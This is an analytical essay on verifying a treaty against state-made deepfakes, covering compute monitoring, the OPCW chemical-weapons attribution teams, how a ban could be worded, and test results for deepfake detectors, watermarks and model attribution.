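Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties mostly want to monitor computing power. Advanced AI needs specialised chips, which are physical objects that a handful of companies produce. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets out ten methods for detecting whether a state is training a banned model or running a banned data centre.

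Five of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues describe need little or no help from the suspected state. Other governments could look for data centres with satellites and infrared cameras, estimate a site's computing from its electricity use, follow chips through customs records, track large payments, and reward insiders for reporting violations. Three other methods need access to data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two would build monitoring into the chips, which would report their location or forbidden uses. Wasil and colleagues list a way around each of the first five, such as putting a data centre underground or next to a power station, and they expect a combination of methods to work better than any single one.

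Later work has made these ideas more detailed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices outside them to intercept data passing between chips or to measure things like power use, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few years of serious effort could make rules about computing in data centres verifiable, even where states use AI for secret work. Its scheme would install verification hardware in data centres and run confidential checks in another data centre that both sides had examined.

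Both teams focus on large projects. Baker and colleagues limit themselves to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, such as training a leading model. A very large automated disinformation operation would also qualify, but a few forged clips would not. They explain that a small job could hide within the sensors' margin of error and would involve too few people for whistleblowers and interviews to be reliable.

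*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. The paper measures size in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Power draw | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
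| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A container 12 metres long, with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Satellites reliably find sites of the largest size in the table if nobody is hiding them. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one in its sample. A forgery unit with ten H100s, which is plenty for short clips, would be a thousandth of the size that satellites can reliably detect. It might not need AI chips at all, since consumer graphics cards can run many image and voice models. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such cards out of their analysis.

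Even finding the computers would not be enough to verify a ban. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. This could show that a chip was in the neighbouring state's capital, but not whether it was being used to forge a politician's voice or dub a film.

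To learn that, somebody would have to look at what the models produce. Harack and colleagues give several reasons why this is harder than checking how a developer trained a model. The same output can be acceptable in one setting and forbidden in another. The records contain private and secret information. A small amount of use can do great damage, so checkers would have to examine a large share of it. Most existing ways to prove which model produced an output are also many times slower than producing the output.

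They suggest that an operator could commit cryptographically to a record of everything its models produce, so that it could not alter the record later, and the verifier could then check random samples. Sampling suits frequent violations. Checkers who examined 1 per cent of outputs would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one of 100 forged clips, but only a 1 per cent chance of seeing a single clip, such as the port video in the invented election case. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers automated checks on all prompts and outputs to detect forbidden research. Using such checks to find forgeries would mean scanning everyone's use of AI in the country, and would still miss a small secret data centre.

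Tools that must be attached to a state's computers also require the access that monitoring from outside was supposed to make unnecessary. An intelligence service that refuses to admit inspectors will not let a rival attach devices to its computers. Even for ordinary data centres, physical inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but notes that the most demanding forms of assurance, which combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring, are not yet feasible.

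Chip monitoring is therefore a promising way to verify a treaty that limits the training of very powerful models, rather than a deepfake ban. Whistleblowing is the method on these lists that best suits a deepfake ban, because it does not depend on how many computers the state uses. Wasil and colleagues point to an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud. In 2018, three insiders shared $83 million under the programme for exposing misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. A treaty fund that offered rewards and asylum would give a future defector like Pasechnik more reason to leave. But a small unit has few potential defectors, and they would be easy to identify.

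### Bodies that name the attacker

Companies and intelligence services can collect evidence, but a treaty also needs somebody to judge it. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for an independent organisation to investigate cyberattacks and publicly name the states behind them. That year, researchers at the RAND Corporation proposed a consortium of technical experts, with no government members, to do this. Governments have created neither, but they have set up two bodies to identify who used chemical weapons in Syria.

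Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after the sarin attack on Ghouta, and gave up the stockpile it had declared. Chemical attacks continued. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, sent a Fact-Finding Mission that could determine only whether somebody had used a chemical weapon. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify the people, groups or governments responsible for attacks that the mission had found at least likely to have happened, and Syria had to cooperate. The investigators graded their evidence and named a culprit only when they judged it at least "sufficient".

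Investigators from the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State for attacks with mustard gas. On 26 October 2017 they reported that they were confident the government was responsible for releasing sarin at Khan Shaykhun that April, which had killed more than 80 people. Russia, Syria's ally, had vetoed an extension of their mandate two days earlier. It vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate in November, and the mechanism closed.

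The convention's members then bypassed the Security Council. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible, and the OPCW set up the Investigation and Identification Team. No state has a veto in the members' conference, so Russia could not end the team's work as it had ended the mechanism's. The team investigates cases on which the earlier investigators had not reached a final conclusion.

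| Report | Attack | Held responsible | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017 (sarin and chlorine) | Syrian air force | 3 years |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 (chlorine) | Syrian air force | 3 years |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 (chlorine) | Syrian air force | Nearly 5 years |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 (mustard gas) | Islamic State | Over 8 years |
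| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 (chlorine) | Syrian air force | Over 9 years |

The findings can be very specific. For one of the Ltamenah attacks, the team named the type of aircraft, the bomb, the airbase and the brigade, in a passage that Al-Bab (2020) reproduces. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which the OPCW says is usual for international fact-finding bodies (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*). A criminal conviction requires much stronger proof. In its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the team describes its job as establishing the facts. It is not a court, and only the members can make a final finding that a state has broken the convention.

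Syria and Russia called the team illegal and refused to cooperate. Its members first entered Syria in February 2025, two months after Bashar al-Assad fell, according to an OPCW progress report (2026). By then the team had published four of its five reports. The last, on Kafr Zeita, was the first with Syrian cooperation (Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026)). The team interviewed dozens of witnesses, analysed samples and studied satellite images (Arab News' *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack* (2026)).

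This is the best evidence that an international body can name a guilty state without that state's consent. But the investigators had advantages they would lack with deepfakes. Syria's opposition had no air force, so a chlorine cylinder that fell from a helicopter pointed to the government or its allies. At Khan Shaykhun, chemists compared the sarin with material from the stockpile that Syria had surrendered under international supervision, and found the same distinctive impurities. They could make that comparison only because Syria had once let inspectors in. Other OPCW staff had visited Douma in 2018 to take samples.

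Forgers leave no such signature if they use the same commercial software as everyone else. The closest equivalent to the helicopter would be records that show somebody giving orders or accounting for money, like the reports OpenAI found. A deepfake attribution team would need a right to obtain those records from companies in member states. It should also answer to a conference that decides by majority vote, and publish its standard of proof before its first case. If a suspected state stayed out of the treaty, the team could still report what the state had done, but could not find it in breach of the treaty.

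Attribution would still be too slow. The finding on Khan Shaykhun came more than six months after the attack, and the OPCW team's findings came at least three years after the attacks. The target of the port video has four days. Agreed laboratories might confirm in that time that the video was fake, which is what the voters most need to know, but the voters would choose their president before any team could name the neighbour as responsible.

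## Can forbidden uses be told from permitted ones?

Laboratories and investigators can report a violation only if governments have agreed on what counts as one. Negotiators drafting the Biological Weapons Convention faced this problem in 1971 and chose a purpose test, which bans work based on its purpose.

### Why the 1972 ban has no list

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective ...". It does not list specific agents or set quantity limits. A state may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill bombs.

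Dual use left the drafters little choice, because a list of forbidden germs would have closed laboratories that study dangerous diseases to prevent them. The list would also have become outdated. Botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, later became a medicine for eye muscle disorders, and genetic engineers have since altered germs in ways that nobody could have listed in 1971.

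Compliance depends on a government's intentions, which outsiders can rarely see. At Sverdlovsk, for example, only insiders could say what Compound 19 was for.

### Russia's definitions and quantities

Russia tried to replace the purpose test during the protocol talks. At the Ad Hoc Group's second session in 1995, it proposed that the protocol define more than a dozen terms from the convention, including "biological weapon", "hostile purposes" and "armed conflict". According to Ward, an angry Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had violated the convention simply because it did not know what the words meant.

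Other Russian papers went further. The negotiators were drawing up a list of agents that states would have to declare. They meant it as a set of examples, but Russia wanted it to be definitive. Russia also proposed threshold quantities for each germ and toxin. A facility would be presumed innocent unless it held more than the threshold, in which case its operators would have to explain why.

Critics said that such rules would create safe harbours, limits within which a state could do weapons work without being challenged. The objection to thresholds is especially strong in biology because bacteria multiply. Twenty doublings turn a gram into about a tonne, so with enough equipment and nutrients a state could hold a legal amount until the week it wanted a weapon. A definitive list of germs has a similar weakness, since a state could cheat by working on one that is not listed.

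Russia also wanted to bar evidence from defectors when states considered a request for an investigation. This would have been a serious loss under a purpose test, because defectors such as Pasechnik had been the best source on what the Soviet laboratories were for.

Ward tells this story from the American side, and there is a reasonable case for definitions. A state accused under a purpose test has no obvious way to prove its innocence, and inspectors without criteria would have to guess. American critics of the protocol made almost the same complaint when they said that visitors could not see intent. But a criterion helps only if it separates weapons work from other work, and the weight of a bacterial culture does not. The chairman's 2001 compromise text defined "biological weapon" and "peaceful purposes" by repeating the words of Article I, which left Russia dissatisfied.

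Negotiators can combine the two kinds of rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends for use as a weapon, and separately lists particular chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may check. In 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, which was not yet on the lists. Using it as a weapon was already illegal because the purpose test covered it, and the members added Novichok agents to the lists the following year.

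### Five cases under two rules

A treaty on deepfakes could follow either model. A purpose rule might ban states from using AI-made media to deceive the public of another state. A checklist rule would ban states from sending abroad any unlabelled AI-made recording that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, whatever the intent. The table applies both rules to five cases.

| Case | Purpose rule | Checklist rule |
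|---|---|---|
| State television broadcasts a labelled satirical video of a foreign leader | Allows it | Allows it |
| An army sends enemy troops a faked order from their general | Allows it, unless the public is also a target | Forbids it |
| Police fake a militant leader's voice to lure followers abroad into a trap | Allows it | Forbids it |
| A state broadcaster uses AI to dub its president's speech into other languages | Unclear if the speech contains lies | Forbids it |
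| An agency releases an unlabelled fake of a foreign candidate | Forbids it | Forbids it |

The purpose rule does better, but partly because the table states each government's purpose, which real verifiers would have to infer. The checklist rule doesn't require knowing the purpose, but it wrongly flags three cases that most governments would want to permit.

Even satire, seemingly the easiest case, can be hard to classify, because somebody can crop out the label and the clip can then spread as genuine. The broadcaster will say that it released a labelled joke, which may be true, or its own covert accounts may have done the cropping. Unlabelled satire causes the opposite problem. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes a network of more than 50 false accounts on X that urged Iranians to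 overthrow their government. One account posted an AI video of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, stealing water from a baby. The checklist rule would forbid this caricature, although hardly anyone would have taken it for real footage.

Military ruses are harder, because the law of war permits any that fall short of perfidy. An army may transmit fake orders that appear to come from the enemy's commanders, but it may not invite officers to a meeting with the Red Cross so that it can ambush them. A deepfake of a general ordering a retreat would therefore often be lawful. The checklist rule would forbid it, so armies would not sign a ban that used that rule.

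An exemption for ruses would be easy to abuse, since soldiers and civilians watch the same channels. Russia could say that the deepfake of Zelensky urging surrender, which ran on television, was meant for Ukrainian troops. Ruses without deepfakes raise the same difficulty. In April 2026 the CIA spread word inside Iran that it had already located an American airman who was still hiding in the mountains, according to Fortune (2026). Iranian civilians, whom Tehran had asked to help capture him, presumably heard the story. If the agency had added a forged recording of an Iranian commander, lawyers could have disputed whom it meant to deceive.

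The checklist rule's worst miss in the Citizen Lab's evidence also comes from a war. On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. At 12:05 an account in the same network posted an AI-generated video of the strike on the prison entrance, and several international news outlets republished it as real. From 12:36 the accounts told people in Tehran that the area was safe and urged them to go to the prison and free the inmates. Few responded. Fittarelli and colleagues judged that an Israeli agency, or a contractor it closely supervised, was most likely running the network, partly because the timing suggested advance knowledge of the attack. The checklist rule would not cover the video, because it showed a building and no identifiable person speaking, but it was far more dangerous than the caricature.

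Whether the police sting is allowed depends on who receives the recording. A voice message to a dozen militants does not deceive the public, so the purpose rule does not ban it. Adding the words "to the public" to the checklist rule would exempt the sting, but it would exempt the fake Kuleba's call to Senator Cardin as well, because that call was also private. Governments that want to allow the sting would have to allow calls like that one, or write a second rule about officials.

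A checklist applied literally can give odd results for dubbing. In an anti-malaria campaign, the footballer David Beckham appears to speak many languages, and an Indian politician has released his own speeches in 20 languages. Neither spoke all the words in those recordings, but the company behind the Beckham video presumably had his consent, and consent is the obvious exception. The purpose rule has a different problem. If a president's speech lies about a war, dubbing it uses AI to deceive a foreign public. Rival governments routinely call each other's broadcasts lies, so a complaint about AI would become a dispute over whether the speech was true.

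Both rules forbid the fake candidate, which is the case that matters most to the neighbour in the invented election. Under the purpose rule, the agency's lawyers can still say that the video was a joke or a leaked training exercise. Under the checklist rule, an unlabelled fake is a violation whatever the excuse. But the agency could instead hire an actor who looks like the challenger, or use AI to invent a port official who claims to have witnessed the bribe. Only the purpose rule would forbid the invented official.

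### Where arms control fails

Political scientists compared 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to satellites, to see how dual use affects arms control. They asked how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and the economy use it. A treaty needs more intrusive checks when military and civilian versions look alike, and those checks expose more secrets when the technology is widely used.

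Long-range missiles became easier to tell from space rockets during the Cold War. In 1964 Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted inspections of both as part of a missile freeze, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and looked quite different from space rockets. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

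In the 1978 and 1979 talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans refused, and both these talks and later ones failed. Governments have reached almost no agreements on technologies that are widespread and whose forbidden uses are hard to tell from permitted ones, such as drones and cyber weapons. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the researchers consider badly flawed because nobody can verify compliance.

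Software for making deepfakes scores badly on both scales, since forgers and film studios can use the same programs. The researchers expect controls on military AI to fail for these reasons. AI was not among the 24 technologies, so this is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour rather than capabilities, and accept that they can respond only after the damage is done.

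Regulating behaviour only partly solves the problem for deepfakes, because the same file can be permitted in one case and forbidden in another. Which it is depends on the circumstances of its release, such as whether it was labelled, who received it and whether the person shown had agreed. Outsiders can often observe these circumstances without entering anyone's offices, so a rule based on them would be easier to check than one based on software or motives.

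### Democracies that want to keep the option

Agreeing on a definition would be easier if only a few governments wanted to make deepfakes. Byman and two colleagues (2024) discuss when democracies might use them in *Government Use Of Deepfakes*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They put five invented scenarios to six people with experience in defence, intelligence or technology, including retired generals and a retired head of an American intelligence agency.

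One scenario resembles the port video with the roles reversed. After a disputed election in a hostile country, Western intelligence agencies propose deepfakes of its leader taking a payoff, laughing at the deaths of protesters and ordering officials to stuff ballot boxes. On the paper's reading of international law, this might be legal because it would probably not count as coercion. The paper still recommends a presumption against deepfakes, arguing that they often fail, that American secrets tend to leak, and that a government caught forging evidence will have trouble getting anyone to believe its real evidence.

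The people interviewed agreed that governments should not deceive their own citizens with deepfakes, but they differed on foreign targets. Several were more comfortable with deepfakes meant for a small audience, such as a forged conversation between two Russian security officials that reaches only Putin. A retired American officer doubted that anyone could keep such material contained, saying "You can't control it." A technology executive favoured a policy of no first use, under which a government would make deepfakes only in reply to an enemy's.

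A compromise that bans only first use would be hard to verify for deepfakes, because their source can remain in doubt for months. A government could release its own fakes and claim to be replying to someone else's. The Geneva Protocol is a precedent for such a rule, since many states joined on condition that they could retaliate if somebody used gas against them first, but an army attacked with gas usually knows who did it.

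In a shorter essay, *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024) list temptations to use them, such as swaying a close election towards a pro-Western party. They propose that the White House run an internal review of each operation, like the one Brookings suggested, with someone from outside government representing the public.

The Intercept (2023) reported that US Special Operations Command, which directs the country's commando forces, was seeking deepfake technology for online propaganda and deception. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, described this as the first confirmation that the military was actively exploring such a use. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) reported that a later wish list from the command still included offensive deepfakes, along with automated systems to influence foreign audiences and "suppress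 dissenting arguments". A spokesman for the command replied that humans oversee its AI tools and that its operations do not target Americans. These requests do not prove that the command has used such tools, but they suggest that American negotiators would enter talks on a ban with exceptions in mind.

More recently, military officials have both warned about AI deception and sought to use it. In August 2026 a Special Operations leader said that AI-enabled deception threatens future operations and makes a large conflict more likely (Tucker 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). Two weeks later the Pentagon was asking small companies for AI "personalities" that would imitate real people on decoy phones and confuse enemy software sifting through phone traffic (Peck 2026, *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones*).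 A treaty could easily permit the decoy phones, since they send nothing to the public. Andrew Lohn, a former White House technology official, made a similar distinction, telling The Intercept that he would not much mind if foreign soldiers were fooled about the timing of a raid.

### A narrow wording

A workable ban should depend on what outsiders can observe, and avoid forbidding things that major governments will insist on doing. The following text tries to do both:

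> No party shall release to the public of another state, or pay or direct others to release, a recording made or altered with digital tools so that a foreign office-holder or candidate appears to say or do something they did not. This ban does not apply if that person has agreed or the recording carries a plain label.

The text does not mention purpose. It uses the term "digital tools" so that investigators need not prove that the forger used AI and not ordinary editing software. It needs no exemption for ruses, because an order sent over an enemy's military radio does not go to the public. The Russian operators' fake recording of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador would violate it, and so would the fake video of Zelensky surrendering, if somebody traced it to a state. The caricature of Khamenei would also violate it, but a government that wants to mock a foreign leader can add a caption.

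The wording does not cover the false footage of Evin Prison, the invented journalists in the Iranian campaign, genuine clips with misleading captions, lookalike actors or private calls to officials. It would probably also miss the Bolivian water company recording, since an employee of a state company is not obviously an office-holder. Covering any of these would mean judging intent or truth again. The case for including the Evin video is the strongest. A separate clause could forbid fake footage of attacks and disasters, but somebody would then have to establish what happened at the scene.

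Even this narrow text would restrict democracies. It would forbid the fakes in three of the five scenarios in Byman's paper (a stolen election, a planned genocide and an imminent invasion) because each shows a foreign leader to a wide public. It would permit the forged conversation meant only for Putin. Governments that accept the paper's general advice would give up little by signing, but some officials will want to keep the option of using a fake to stop a genocide, since it might save many lives.

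Governments could test the wording before they negotiate over it. They could collect a hundred real recordings, including some that investigators have linked to Western governments, and give them to lawyers from countries that distrust one another. The lawyers would be given the facts about each recording, including who released it, and would independently decide whether it broke the purpose rule, the checklist rule or the narrow text. If American, Chinese and Brazilian lawyers agreed on nearly all the recordings under one of the rules, that rule would be clear enough for a treaty. If they disagreed mainly about recordings from their own side, better drafting would not help.

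## Can forensics show that a recording is fake and what made it?

The lawyers in that exercise would know who had released each recording and whether it was genuine. Investigators of a real complaint would often start with only a file that had passed through several accounts and apps. They could run a detector, which is software that estimates whether a recording came from a camera or an AI model. They could look for a provenance mark showing which tool made the file. They could also compare the file with the output of known AI models to find the closest match.

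### How detectors work

Researchers build a detector by training a model on thousands of recordings labeled as real or generated. Early detectors relied on particular flaws, such as regular patterns that image generators left in the fine detail of a picture, or odd blinking in videos of faces. Newer ones usually start from a large general-purpose vision model. Some also check for motion that changes implausibly from one frame to the next.

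The detector gives each new recording a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a recording counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but wrongly flags more real recordings. Researchers therefore often report AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real recording. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100 per cent, and guessing gives 50 per cent.

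Many detectors score 99 per cent or more on the test sets that their developers report, but by 2024 those scores were a poor guide to how well they detected deepfakes circulating on social media. On a set that researchers collected that year, open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). Generators have improved a lot since then, so the tests that matter now are those from 2025 and 2026.

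### Tests on political video

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine published detectors on the kind of clip most relevant to a deepfake ban, in which one person speaks to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They had an AI model describe each of 271 real clips, then used the descriptions to make 2,420 matching fakes with seven recent video generators. Some of the fakes also started from the first frame of the real clip. All nine detectors had been trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated face videos.

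The two best detectors on an existing test of face swaps and talking faces had AUCs of 94.3 and 92.3 per cent. On the new clips they scored 49.8 and 63.1, and none of the nine detectors scored above 69.7. One detector scored 34.5 on clips from commercial generators, so it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real footage.

People did not do much better. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched short clips without sound. They spotted 52.6 per cent of the fakes and recognised 76 per cent of the real clips. They spotted only a quarter of the fakes from the most convincing generator, about the same rate at which they mistook real clips for fakes, so in effect they could not tell those fakes from real footage. Several detectors did comparatively well on the same generator, with AUCs of around 80. People and software seem to notice different things, which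 is a reason to use both. Investigators of a real case could also examine the voice and whether it matches the lips, which the volunteers could not do with silent clips.

Much of the failure came from outdated training data. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one recent open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on clips from four commercial generators, none of which it had been trained on.

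| Generator | AUC before retraining (%) | AUC after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 66.5 | 96.8 |
| Veo 3.1 | 76.6 | 95.6 |
| Wan 2.6 | 88.3 | 93.1 |
| Kling 3.0 | 71.0 | 69.9 |

The retrained detector was good at recognising clips from three of the four generators but no better than before on Kling. Retraining on clips from a different generator left the average score almost unchanged, and retraining on clips from a third lowered it. A laboratory that keeps its detector current can therefore do much better than the headline results suggest, but it cannot assume that the detector will work on a generator it has not tested.

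Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (*CivicBench*, 2026) made 10,800 clips of invented politicians with eight freely downloadable generators. They compared these with 2,632 real clips from sources such as the White House, the US Senate and the Kremlin. Published detectors trained on general AI video reached AUCs between 44.8 and 78.1 per cent. At thresholds meant to flag 5 per cent of real footage, these detectors flagged between 10.6 and 15.1 per cent. Cakiroglu and colleagues then trained their own detector, which reached an AUC of 94.1 per cent but still wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of real clips. They also showed that whoever uploads a clip can push most published detectors towards calling a fake clip real, or a real clip fake, with changes too small for viewers to notice.

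Both of these tests used fakes that researchers had made. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead used 232 images and 173 videos that had spread on social media, taken from a database of political deepfake incidents, most of them American. Detectors from universities and a US government research programme reached AUCs of at most about 75 per cent. Some commercial tools did much better on images, and the most accurate, from Reality Defender, was right 93.5 per cent of the time.

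Video was harder. The three commercial tools that Lin and colleagues tested on it in September 2025 were right 45 to 77 per cent of the time. About 82 per cent of the videos were fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would have beaten all three. One tool labelled about two-thirds of the fake videos real. The best AUC on video, 85 per cent, came from a general-purpose chatbot, GPT-5. Its result may be partly due to such systems being able to search the web for what others have written about a clip, which would help much less with a newly released video. Only about 30 of the videos were real, so the test provides little evidence of how often these systems flag real videos as fake.

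### Photographs and sound

False alarms are the main worry with photographs, because phones now use AI to sharpen and combine images as they take them. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve detectors on 9,115 real smartphone photographs. Several detectors flagged no more than 11 per cent of the photographs as fake when their thresholds were set using fakes from an older generation of AI, but between 17 and 91 per cent when the thresholds were set using modern fakes.

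The modern fakes came from a competition described in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026). Its organisers assembled 294,500 images, including output from 42 generators, and distorted some of them with 36 kinds of processing, such as blurring and compression. On a sample of these images, no detector in von Stryk and Keuper's test had an AUC above 62.4 per cent. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the best caught 13.5 per cent of the fakes. Von Stryk and Keuper tested the detectors as published, whereas the competitors trained new ones for the task, so the figures show what an investigator would get from free software, not the best that anyone can do. On the other hand, the real photographs came mostly from older phones, and newer phones process their pictures more heavily.

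Audio matters at least as much as images, since a forged phone call needs no pictures. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested a detector on speech from 138 voice-generating systems. It was right 94.5 per cent of the time overall, but only about 84 per cent on voices from the kinds of model that now dominate open-source speech generation.

Those recordings were clean. In another test, researchers played real and fake speech through loudspeakers and recorded it again. Detectors not trained on such material had equal error rates of 38 to 56 per cent, according to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a company that sells detection software. The equal error rate is the rate of mistakes at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real recordings, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. A supposedly leaked recording of a private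 conversation would often have sound quality similar to that of the re-recorded speech.

### Marks that tools attach

A detector estimates a file's origin from how the file looks or sounds. Provenance marks, which come in two main types, are deliberate records of that origin.

One way to trace a recording's origin is signed metadata, usually under a standard called C2PA, named after the industry group that wrote it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When a camera, an editing program or an AI model saves a file, it also writes a record of what made the file and how. The record includes a digital fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, and the tool signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If somebody later changes the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered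 the record since the tool signed it, but not that the scene in the picture happened.

The other type is a hidden watermark. Google DeepMind's SynthID, the most widely used, makes small changes throughout an image, video or sound recording that matching software can recognise. People should not notice the changes, but they should survive cropping, compression and screenshots (Rijo 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). A watermark holds less information than a signed record but usually lasts longer, so it makes sense to use both. OpenAI began combining SynthID with C2PA records in May 2026 (Voss 2026, *AI Content Detection via Watermarking Hits 95%*).

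Watermarks on AI-generated content have spread quickly. Google says that more than 180 billion pieces of content carry its SynthID watermark, and its partners include OpenAI and Nvidia (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*). On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID detector to the public (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The detector covers the marks of four companies (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), and Apple's models should follow "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). Google bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026), so a treaty body could check one suspicious clip this way but would need Google's agreement to scan a whole platform.

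The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer generative tools to mark the output in a way machines can detect. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require online services to put a visible label on AI content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. They also forbid people to remove or forge the labels maliciously. These duties fall mainly on companies that serve the public. An intelligence agency that runs its own model would have no reason to mark anything. The eight open generators in the CivicBench test leave no mark.

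Even if a recording is marked, the mark may not last. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, compares watermarks under the same conditions. In one set of tests, with false alarms held to one in a thousand, software could still read one of the sturdiest watermarks in 99.8 per cent of images after one kind of AI processing, but in only 36.3 per cent after another. Signed records are easier to lose because they are separate from the picture. Investigators can therefore infer almost nothing from the absence of a mark.

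Finding a mark is much stronger evidence than finding none, but it is not proof. An audit that Jia and colleagues cite found that outsiders without the secret keys could remove or imitate the watermarks of some image generators. Forgery is the greater danger for a treaty because it could frame somebody. If the agency in the invented election case put a foreign company's mark on the port video, investigators would go to the wrong company and perhaps accuse the wrong country. A forger could also make a genuine recording look fake by adding an AI mark. The company whose mark appears could partly guard against forgery by checking whether its records show that it made the file.

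### Matching a file to the model that made it

Even without a mark, a file may contain traces of the model that made it, because generators build images in different ways and leave different statistical patterns. One detector in the DF26 test had an AUC of 92.9 per cent on text-to-video clips from Wan 2.2 but 56.7 per cent on those from HunyuanVideo 1.5. This inconsistency makes the detector less reliable, but it suggests that generators differ enough for investigators to tell some of them apart.

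To identify the model that made a suspicious file, investigators collect sample output from many known models, measure the patterns in each model's samples and in the file, and look for the closest fit. Recent methods can sometimes distinguish the developer, the model and even the version. Some use a searchable library of samples, which investigators can extend to a new model with only a few examples.

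Forensic tools may fail to identify the model that made a clip if it isn't on their list of candidates. If investigators have samples from 20 models and a 21st made the clip, a program that must choose from the list will attribute the clip to one of the 20, possibly with high confidence, unless its designers have allowed it to return "none of these". An agency could also use a model that nobody else has, or train a public one further, which Jia and colleagues say makes the original model harder to identify. Several models may also have been used to make a clip, with one making the face and another the voice.

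These tools also age quickly. Lin and colleagues tested one from the American government programme on telling fake images from real ones, and its AUC was about 30 per cent. Researchers had built it for the harder job of identifying which generator made an image. It dated from an earlier generation of image models, so the result is weak evidence about newer tools, but a treaty laboratory would have to keep updating its library.

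A match can still show investigators which company to ask for records. It can also expose a false date, since a video supposedly from 2023 cannot be genuine if a model released in 2026 made it. But a match to popular commercial software, like the program behind the port video, reveals little about who used it.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a verification body scans a million clips from social media, of which 1,000 are a state's fakes. Its detector, which is much better than most of those in the tests above, catches 95 per cent of these fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other clips.

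| | Clips | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The state's fakes | 1,000 | 950 |
| All other clips | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,900 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the flags would be right, because genuine clips outnumber fakes by almost a thousand to one and the detector wrongly flags a modest share of them. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a defence that stops 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1 per cent of harmless exchanges. If one exchange in 1,000 is an attack, 8.3 per cent of the defence's interventions are justified.

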